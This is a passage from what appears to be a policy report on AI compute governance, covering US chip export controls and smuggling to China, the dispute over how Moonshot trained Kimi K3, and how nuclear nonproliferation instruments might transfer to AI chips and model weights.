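Current models also have trouble planning experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had not applied it.

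A trained biologist could supply such hints, but a beginner would not know which ones to give. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts comes first and matters more than help for beginners. If so, a terrorist group with one trained member is a greater concern than an untrained individual, and a trial with beginners is weak evidence about the risk from such a group.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 results make a benefit that large unlikely for models of that time.

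### Countries with money but no chip industry

A rich country that makes no AI chips can buy them, rent them abroad, or pay for access to a foreign company's model. In each case, a foreign government or company can refuse to supply the country or cut it off later. The country's safest option is to download an open-weight model and run it on chips it already owns.

Some uses of AI need only a few chips. By the earlier estimate for surveillance, reading 10,000 tokens a day from each of ten million people with Kimi K3 would take about 37 chips, costing under $2 million. A small authoritarian state could buy that many even under fairly strict limits. Replacing much of its civil service or research staff with agents would take thousands of chips, and training a frontier model tens of thousands.

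A country that already has a large stock of AI chips can keep using them if exporters stop selling, but its share of the world's AI computing power will shrink. The total computing power of the world's AI chips recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the country's share would fall to 38 per cent of its original level after one year and 15 per cent after two. The country could still run the models it has, and any new ones small enough for its chips, but training competitive models would become increasingly hard.

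A sanctioned state has to buy in secret, which gets riskier as the quantity grows. Suppose it smuggles in one eight-chip server at a time, and investigators have an independent 1 per cent chance of discovering each shipment.

| Chips needed | Shipments | Chance that investigators discover none |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 99% |
| 640 | 80 | 45% |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.004% |

The 1 per cent figure is an illustration. Larger shipments would mean fewer chances to get caught, and discovering one shipment would not necessarily stop the rest. The state could also rent chips abroad through front companies, which avoids smuggling, but the provider could switch them off. Either way, the state has a much better chance of hiding the hardware for one copy than for thousands.

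### How a great power differs

A great power can keep training successor models without depending entirely on foreign permission. This is true even of China, which has far fewer chips than the United States. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 H100s, and Huawei's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to about 27 times that many. China could not use all of these chips for such runs, because many have slow memory and others must serve customers. A chip shortage limits how many models such a country can train, how much research it can do and how widely it can use the results.

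Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a nation's power will depend on the number of AI chips it has as well as the quality of its models. Two countries with the same copied model would then be unequal in power if one could run a hundred times as many agents. Small states and large firms face the same constraint but have fewer ways to make up a chip shortage.

Great powers also face sabotage by rivals, a barrier that matters less to other actors. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that seems close to dominance in AI to face cyberattacks on its projects, or even physical strikes on its data centres. They call this deterrent "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It could work against a large training project, whose data centre is hard to hide and slow to replace, but would be of little use against one copied model on a rented server.

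### Do chip limits bind only those who want scale?

Given these costs, limits on chips restrict anyone who wants to run many copies or train new models, chiefly states and large firms, but hardly restrict someone who needs only one capable copy.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about using chip controls against small actors, and expect their proposed tracking to keep chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states. To stop such an actor from running a model like Kimi K3, tracking would have to find eight chips, when Nvidia alone makes nearly six million a year. Their proposal makes more sense for models that have not yet escaped. Tracking could also stop a pariah state from training its own model, which takes thousands of times as many chips as running one.

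Larger models could also make chip limits more effective against small actors. A model ten times the size of Kimi K3, stored in the same way, would need about 80 chips, or $4 million of hardware. Few individuals could buy that, but many could afford to rent it for an afternoon at $360 to $720 an hour. The protection would also fade as developers built smaller models with the same ability. Models that fit on one gaming card have trailed the frontier by about a year.

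Even someone with only one copy of a model benefits from more computing power. Chrome withstood about $100,000 worth of attempts, but an attacker with $10 million could try many more approaches. The high price of computing therefore protects difficult targets from attackers with little money, though this protection weakens as prices fall and models improve.

The rule is least accurate for states with limited goals. A government that wants to read its citizens' messages, or to find one flaw in a neighbour's power grid, may need no more chips than a company or a criminal gang. The government is also likely to have trained staff, so it could get more out of each copy of a model.

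Defenders also need only one capable copy. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox study supports Papadatos on speed, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build each attack, while Firefox and Chrome now issue updates weekly.

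## How chip export controls have performed

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips from China, which is the fullest test of limits on chips so far. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get to develop and deploy frontier models.

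### The rules up to May 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence and which applications to approve. For years it reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless it saw a strong reason not to.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
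| November 2023 | Licences also required for Chinese companies' operations in other countries |
| December 2024 | Wider controls on products that foreign companies make with US technology |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule: licences for AI chips worldwide |
| May 2025 | US government announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 |
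| May 2026 | Guidance confirming the 2023 requirement |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

The most ambitious of these controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms. It also added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, and the new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so worldwide licensing was never tested.

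The diffusion rule had absorbed the 2023 requirement on Chinese companies' foreign operations, so dropping the rule led exporters to ask whether they still needed a licence to ship chips to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that they did. The guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had.

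The January 2026 rule moved in the other direction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application to sell China the H200 or a similar chip on its merits, if the sale meets these conditions:

- The chip scores below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP) and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 and H200 score about 15,800.
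- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau do not exceed half of its shipments to US customers.
- The sale does not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent US laboratory tests samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.
- The buyer screens its users, and the exporter lists any remote users from China and seven other countries.

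Nvidia's newer B300 does not meet the first condition because its memory bandwidth is 8,000 GB per second. The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, eleven months after the US government first allowed the sales. Their combined computing power is less than 5 per cent of what Huawei is likely to produce in 2026, though it would be enough for one 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP if a single developer had all the chips. The low number may reflect Beijing's own import controls as well as US conditions.

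The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judged in February that H200 sales would help Chinese developers make up for their shortage of compute in the short term. The policy's long-term benefit was supposed to be slowing China's effort to replace American chips, but the paper found no sign that the sales were doing so.

### Smuggling

Chinese companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips into China or by renting chips that stay abroad. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, may have helped them do both. Grunewald cites reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000.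 Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

In another case, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro faces charges of smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald notes that these servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In most of the cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company had ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need.

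Analysts have estimated the total in different ways. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases using a probabilistic model. Epoch AI added up reported allegations, most of which no court has tested. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) used SemiAnalysis's private data on where AI chips go after production.

| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled or diverted |
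|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips |

A supply of 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, or enough newer chips, like those at Colossus 2, to equal about 1.7 million H100s. The SemiAnalysis figure is thus four to six times Epoch AI's. It covers almost a year more than Epoch AI's and includes chips that no journalist or prosecutor has traced, but outsiders cannot check the data behind it.

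### What trade statistics can show

Part of the evidence for SemiAnalysis's case is public. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compared the value of servers that Taiwan records exporting to China with the value that China records importing from Taiwan. China's figure was 75 times Taiwan's. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figure.

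The gap shows that servers take indirect routes, but not that anyone broke the law. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which companies may sell to China freely. Licensed H200s could also widen the gap, because they ship from the United States after testing there but may still count as Taiwanese when they arrive in China.

Prices are better evidence. Servers reaching China from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, about the price of an eight-chip AI server and far more than an ordinary one. The average rose sharply in 2026, to above the average for servers going to the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

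$11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, containing 220,000 chips in total. A current eight-chip server draws about 14 kilowatts, so they would use nearly 400 megawatts, about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must come from other years, other routes or SemiAnalysis's private data. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States.

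Customs data also don't show the type of chip or its final user, and they exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But even 220,000 chips is a lot to smuggle. If investigators had a 1 per cent chance of discovering each eight-chip server, as in the earlier illustration, they would almost certainly have found some of the servers and could have used them to trace others. Either the real chance of discovery is lower, smugglers move many servers at a time, or discoveries have not stopped the trade.

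### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, a position it reaffirmed in 2014. However, the owner of the chips could not be a Chinese company or have a Chinese parent.

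Data centres in Malaysia became a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Parekh (2026), *AI*. Parekh argues that the US government had largely chosen this system and had good reasons to.

King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could be adding over 60 per cent to China's AI compute. King also thinks the controls on buying chips are, on the whole, working. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, which is roughly consistent with figures from King and Epoch AI. If legally owned chips count as 100, the smuggling alleged by Epoch AI adds 25 and rental, by King's figure, adds 60, so the two routes provide 85 out of 185, or 46 per cent. The estimates cover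 different periods, though, so the match may be partly luck.

Patel and colleagues argue for keeping chip rental legal because American companies earn the profits and the US government can watch what Chinese developers do and cut them off almost instantly. Rented chips therefore remain excludable, unlike smuggled ones. Patel and colleagues also argue that rental gives China slightly less reason to use its own chips.

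However, cutting off a customer stops only its future computing. A developer that has finished a training run can download the weights and keep them after its account is closed. Monitoring also requires the provider to know who its customers are and to report what it sees. Megaspeed's close ties to its Chinese customers suggest that some providers would not do this reliably.

### The rule of November 2026

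The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, blocked much of the access to advanced chips through rental. The government released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect when published on 19 November. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will decide on applications case by case. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence before it starts such a service.

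Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, summed across all the chips providing the service. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take about a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years for 10²⁶. They could still run about 30 copies of Kimi K3, at 24 chips each. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training but still allows small-scale use.

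A developer might try to stay below the limit by dividing its work among smaller data centres. It would need about 42 of them, with 760 H100s each, to match the 32,000 chips of the example run. The rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a single system, which should cover one training run spread over many sites. It may not cover separate experiments at unconnected sites, and such experiments make up much of a developer's research.

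The rule has several other parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate who owns or controls their customers.
- Factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer comes from a restricted country. This addresses the kind of deception by which Huawei's shell companies obtained TSMC dies.
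- Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions".

The licence for data centres does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in shops and on social media. These systems can run on the same chips as language models, so a provider has to check what its customer is doing with them. Another gap is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues noted in December. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access, known as RASA.

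Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans to related projects. It is too early to know how much compute Chinese companies have lost.

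### How Moonshot trained Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the open-weight model closest to the frontier in July 2026, so both sides of the export control debate cite it. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, notes the industry's interest in how nearly it matched leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited compute. If a company can come that close with few chips, restricting chips seems pointless.

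Within a week of the launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave a different explanation. He said in a post that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used more GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models (reported in Stan, 2026, *White House*). The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese companies. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports the government's position that Moonshot bought systems from the Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, and rented time on foreign clouds.

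Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) said the accusation lacked evidence.

In November, Chinese financing documents appeared to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300 chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). According to Grunewald, the servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

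Even if those servers are genuine, they are too few to explain how Kimi K3 was trained. Cunningham estimates that the final training run would take five days on 50,000 GB300s, or 250,000 chip-days. The 32 servers have 256 chips in total, which would take about 2.7 years to do the same work, though they could run 32 copies of the finished model.

By the same estimate, about 4,200 GB300s could finish the final run in two months, less than a tenth of the number of chips Nvidia could not find in its first audit of Megaspeed. The research before that run would take more. A government can therefore tolerate some diversion if it is trying to reduce a country's total compute, but it has to prevent nearly all diversion to stop one well-organised company from training one model.

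Legality also depends on where the chips were. Supplying GB300 servers to Moonshot in China without a licence would break the rules, but renting GB300s in Thailand was generally legal in July if their owner was not Chinese. Morrison Foerster considers some statements in the November rule about the legality of such earlier arrangements to be contestable.

Kimi K3 would be good evidence against the controls if Moonshot had trained it on Chinese chips or on Nvidia chips that it could lawfully buy. If Moonshot used thousands of GB300s, the controls leaked, and we learn little about what it could have done without those chips. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese developers use Blackwell chips and that Nvidia knows it. Nobody has published records showing which chips Moonshot used for the final training run.

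### Fewer chips, slower models or less use

The strongest evidence that the controls work is the number of chips China has. If Epoch AI's 300,000 allegedly diverted H100-equivalents equal a quarter of what China had legally imported or made by the end of 2025, the legal total was about 1.2 million. Adding the diverted chips gives China about 1.5 million, less than the 1.7 million that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI alone. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Huawei to produce only a few per cent of Nvidia's computing power, so China is unlikely to make up the difference itself soon.

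These totals are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten for its own estimate, mainly because little is known about rental and smuggling. It says that without a credible number, judgements of the controls' success are hunches. The controls also did not cause the whole gap, since Beijing discouraged some purchases and Chinese companies have less money to spend than their American rivals.

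There is less evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and studies disagree about whether the general lag is growing. Supporters of the controls can reply that Chinese developers would be level or ahead with more chips. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's hardware suggests that the choice of chip can delay developers. But developers who are behind can also distil models and copy published methods, so their lag is a poor measure of how many chips they have.

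A shortage is more likely to show in how widely Chinese companies can offer their models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot wanted Nvidia capacity in Europe mainly for inference. That is consistent with a shortage, though a company with European customers might want servers there anyway.

A developer that is short of chips can also publish its model's weights and let other companies run the model. In August, China Money Network reported that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30 per cent of the revenue from Kimi K3 on their clouds. American companies would then run the model on American chips. Export controls can therefore limit how much Moonshot serves from its own computers without limiting worldwide use of its model.

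### Evidence that would settle more of the dispute

The most direct evidence would be records showing which chips a few leading Chinese models used, where, and for how many chip-hours. A strong model trained entirely on Huawei chips, with a research budget to match, would weaken the case for controls far more than Kimi K3 does. Evidence that most leading models depend on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips would strengthen the case for enforcing the controls.

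The November rule also provides a test. Rental supplies 60 of the 185 units in the rough sum above, so losing it would leave 68 per cent of the compute. In Greenblatt's simple model, with research labour unchanged, that would slow progress to about 84 per cent of its previous rate, putting Chinese developers roughly two months further behind after a year. Losing smuggled chips as well would increase this to about three months. The lag of a single model such as Kimi K3 is uncertain by about two months in either direction, so an effect of this size would be detectable only over several releases.

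Comparing developers with one another would help show the effect of the controls, because Huawei's output, H200 sales and American progress will all change during the same year. If the controls matter, developers that relied on rented chips in South-East Asia should lose ground to those that already used chips in China. The comparison would be less reliable if a developer switched to smuggled chips.

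A shortage would show up in prices sooner than in benchmarks. If renting a B300 costs much more in China than in the United States, the controls are raising Chinese developers' costs even if their models keep up. Tighter usage limits or higher prices for Chinese models after February 2027 would also suggest a shortage. If prices stay close to American ones, either Chinese companies are still getting the chips they want or Huawei is making up the shortfall.

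## Nuclear nonproliferation instruments and their AI counterparts

Governments use export controls and several other instruments to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and writers on AI have proposed versions of most of them. The nuclear instruments depend on the fact that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, neither of which occurs naturally in usable form. A country has to make them in specialised plants, and any kilogram that goes into a bomb is missing from wherever it was before.

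The central agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that treaty members without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

### Supplier lists

Article III of the NPT forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspections) apply. The treaty did not specify this equipment, so 15 supplier states met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 to draw up a list. The group became known as the Zangger Committee, after its Swiss chairman. Its list is called the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. According to the Zangger Committee (2026), it now has 39 members, which apply the list through their own export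 laws but are not legally bound by it.

In 1974, India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Seven suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The founders included the Soviet Union as well as the United States and its allies (National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*). The group's rules apply to sales to every country without nuclear weapons, whereas the Zangger Committee's apply only to sales to those outside the NPT (NTI, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

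Iraq, a treaty member, exposed another gap. For much of its secret weapons programme, it bought dual-use goods, which the lists did not cover, and used them to build equipment that the lists did cover (the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* describes the method without naming Iraq). In 1992, the group added a second list, of dual-use goods such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. Officials judge whether the goods suit the buyer's stated purpose, and can refuse unlisted goods that they suspect are for a weapons programme. Members tell one another about refusals so that a buyer can't just try another country.

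The group does not check whether its members follow the rules. Russia sold nuclear fuel to India, and China sold reactors to Pakistan, claiming exceptions that other members thought did not apply. Reitmann adds that members have shared less information as relations between them have worsened.

The worst failure was the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s, Khan took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a Dutch company to Pakistan. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It had parts made in countries with weak export controls, including Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai.

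A centrifuge design is information, so it can be copied about as easily as a model's weights. Pakistan and Iran took years to build working plants from the designs. Libya bought designs and thousands of parts, yet had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges when it abandoned its programme in 2003. The designs were valuable, but each country still needed machines, materials and skill.

### Material accounting and inspection

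Under safeguards, a country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with what they count and measure. They also take samples and install cameras and seals. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but doesn't prevent theft. Ansari argues that security features for monitoring AI chips should likewise reveal tampering rather than make it impossible.

Accounting requires a decision about how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level.

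An advisory group proposed these figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. They include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing and are not the minimum needed for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore already considers too small.

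Inspectors also need to discover a diversion in time for other governments to respond. The IAEA plans its visits around conversion time, the time a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The agency's glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once, from protracted diversion, in which someone takes a little at a time.

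Accounting for declared material doesn't reveal undeclared plants. Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Even so, Iran concealed its enrichment plant at Natanz until 2002.

In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where another Iranian enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the campaign. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

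### Other nuclear instruments

**Limits on enrichment and reprocessing.** Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons designers prefer about 90. The same centrifuges can make either, and reaching 20 per cent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium. Reprocessing, the other route to a bomb, chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Nuclear Suppliers Group members set extra conditions on exports of equipment for either process, such as requiring the buyer to have an Additional Protocol. But the NPT bans neither process, so a member can legally come close to a bomb. Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent before the 2025 strikes.

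**Physical protection.** Guards, fences and vaults work because a thief has to carry the material away, leaving a gap in the inventory. An international convention sets standards for protecting nuclear material, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes protection a condition of supply. The collapse of the Soviet Union severely strained this system by leaving enriched uranium poorly guarded. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the American Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped secure the uranium, as evidence that rivals can cooperate on dangerous materials.

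**Interdiction.** Since 2003, states in the Proliferation Security Initiative have cooperated to stop suspicious shipments at sea and at borders. In October 2003, a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy at the request of Western governments, and officials there found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Radiation detectors would not have found the parts, because they were not radioactive. Intelligence agencies had been following A. Q. Khan's network, which had already made many deliveries.

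Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. This bargain is possible because a country can generate nuclear electricity without its own enrichment or reprocessing plants. The obligations are unequal. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA inspects only selected facilities in the five nuclear powers in the treaty, under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

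The bargain is under strain. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the treaty's 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after other regional disputes had blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

### Could there be a significant quantity of chips?

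An equivalent figure for AI would be the number of chips needed to train a model with a particular dangerous capability. Suppose training takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, or about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The table shows how the number of chips would fall at the yearly rates of improvement given earlier.

| | Methods improve 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,000 H100s | 32,000 | 32,000 |
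| After one year | 16,000 | 10,700 | 5,300 |
| After two years | 8,000 | 3,600 | 890 |
| After three years | 4,000 | 1,200 | 150 |

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb can fall as designs improve, but physics limits how far it can fall. If it fell sixfold a year, the significant quantity would drop from 8 kg to 37 grams in three years. By Moore's reasoning, the IAEA would have to inspect more than 200 times as often.

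Regulators could lower the number every year, but they would have to predict algorithmic progress, and the number would eventually cover ordinary businesses and universities. Chips also differ from plutonium in other ways that make any single number less useful:

- A developer can trade chips for time. The same run takes 8,000 H100s about a year, so the relevant quantity is chip-hours, whereas 2 kg of plutonium doesn't become 8 kg if its owner waits.
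- Training doesn't use up the chips. A bomb consumes its plutonium, but the same 32,000 chips can train another model afterwards.
- One successful diversion can supply everyone. A country that diverts 8 kg of plutonium may get one bomb, while a developer that diverts enough chips gets a model that anyone can copy.

For running a model, the number is too low to be practical from the start, since eight large chips are enough for Kimi K3.

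A threshold makes more sense for identifying frontier developers than for preventing one fixed capability, because it can then rise as training runs grow. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, on the grounds that the computing used for frontier training had been doubling about every six months. A regulator worried about one fixed capability would instead need to lower the threshold as methods improve, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

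Timely detection is difficult too. The closest AI counterpart to conversion time is the length of the training run. The table below shows how many H100s could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in the conversion time the IAEA estimates for each nuclear material. The IAEA's estimates assume that a country has already built its factories and tested the other parts of the bomb, and the chip figures likewise assume that the developer has its data and code ready.

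| Diverted nuclear material | Conversion time | H100s that could finish the run in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 290,000–410,000 |
| Their pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 140,000–410,000 |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 32,000–96,000 |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 8,000–32,000 |

The largest data centres are outside this range. Colossus 2, with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, could in principle finish the run in less than three days. It could also spread the run over 90 days using 3 per cent of its chips, which resembles protracted diversion.

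In both cases, an inspector who counted the chips would find all of them in place. Missing plutonium is evidence of diversion, but a chip used to train a forbidden model stays in its rack. Inspectors therefore have to check how chips are used as well as where they are.

### How well each instrument transfers

The verdicts in the table apply to the technology of late 2026. "Holds" means the AI counterpart works for much the same physical reason as the nuclear instrument.

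| Nuclear instrument | Closest AI counterpart | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier lists for equipment that makes bomb material | Export controls on chipmaking machines | Holds | One company makes EUV machines, which are huge and take years to replace |
| Supplier lists for nuclear material | Export controls on AI chips | Holds in part | Few companies make the best chips, but smuggling and Chinese production reduce the effect |
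| Accounting and inspection | Counting chips and checking their use | Holds in part | Chips are solid objects that inspectors can count, but a full count doesn't show what they computed |
| Accounting and inspection | Keeping track of every copy of a model's weights | Fails | Copying a file leaves the original intact and nothing missing |
| Significant quantity and timely detection | A fixed number of chips that triggers inspection | Fails | The number needed for a given capability keeps falling, and large sites can finish a run in days |
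| Limits on enrichment and reprocessing | Licences for large training runs | Holds in part | Frontier training needs thousands of chips, but a published model lets others skip most of the work |
| Physical protection | Security for unreleased weights | Holds in part | Guards can protect a few servers, but one successful theft is permanent |
| Interdiction | Seizing smuggled chips | Holds in part | Large orders of servers have to travel as cargo, though they look like ordinary computers |
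| Interdiction | Stopping weights from crossing borders | Fails | A file can cross a border over an ordinary internet connection |
| Treaty bargain | Access to chips in return for safety rules | Holds in part | Countries want new chips, but open-weight models give them much of the benefit without any promise |

How well training licences work depends on what developers publish. A country that buys uranium enriched to 20 per cent has skipped about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade. Someone who fine-tunes a strong open-weight model for a dangerous task can skip an even larger share of the work of building a dangerous model. Nuclear suppliers restrict sales of such uranium, but some AI companies publish their models for anyone to download.

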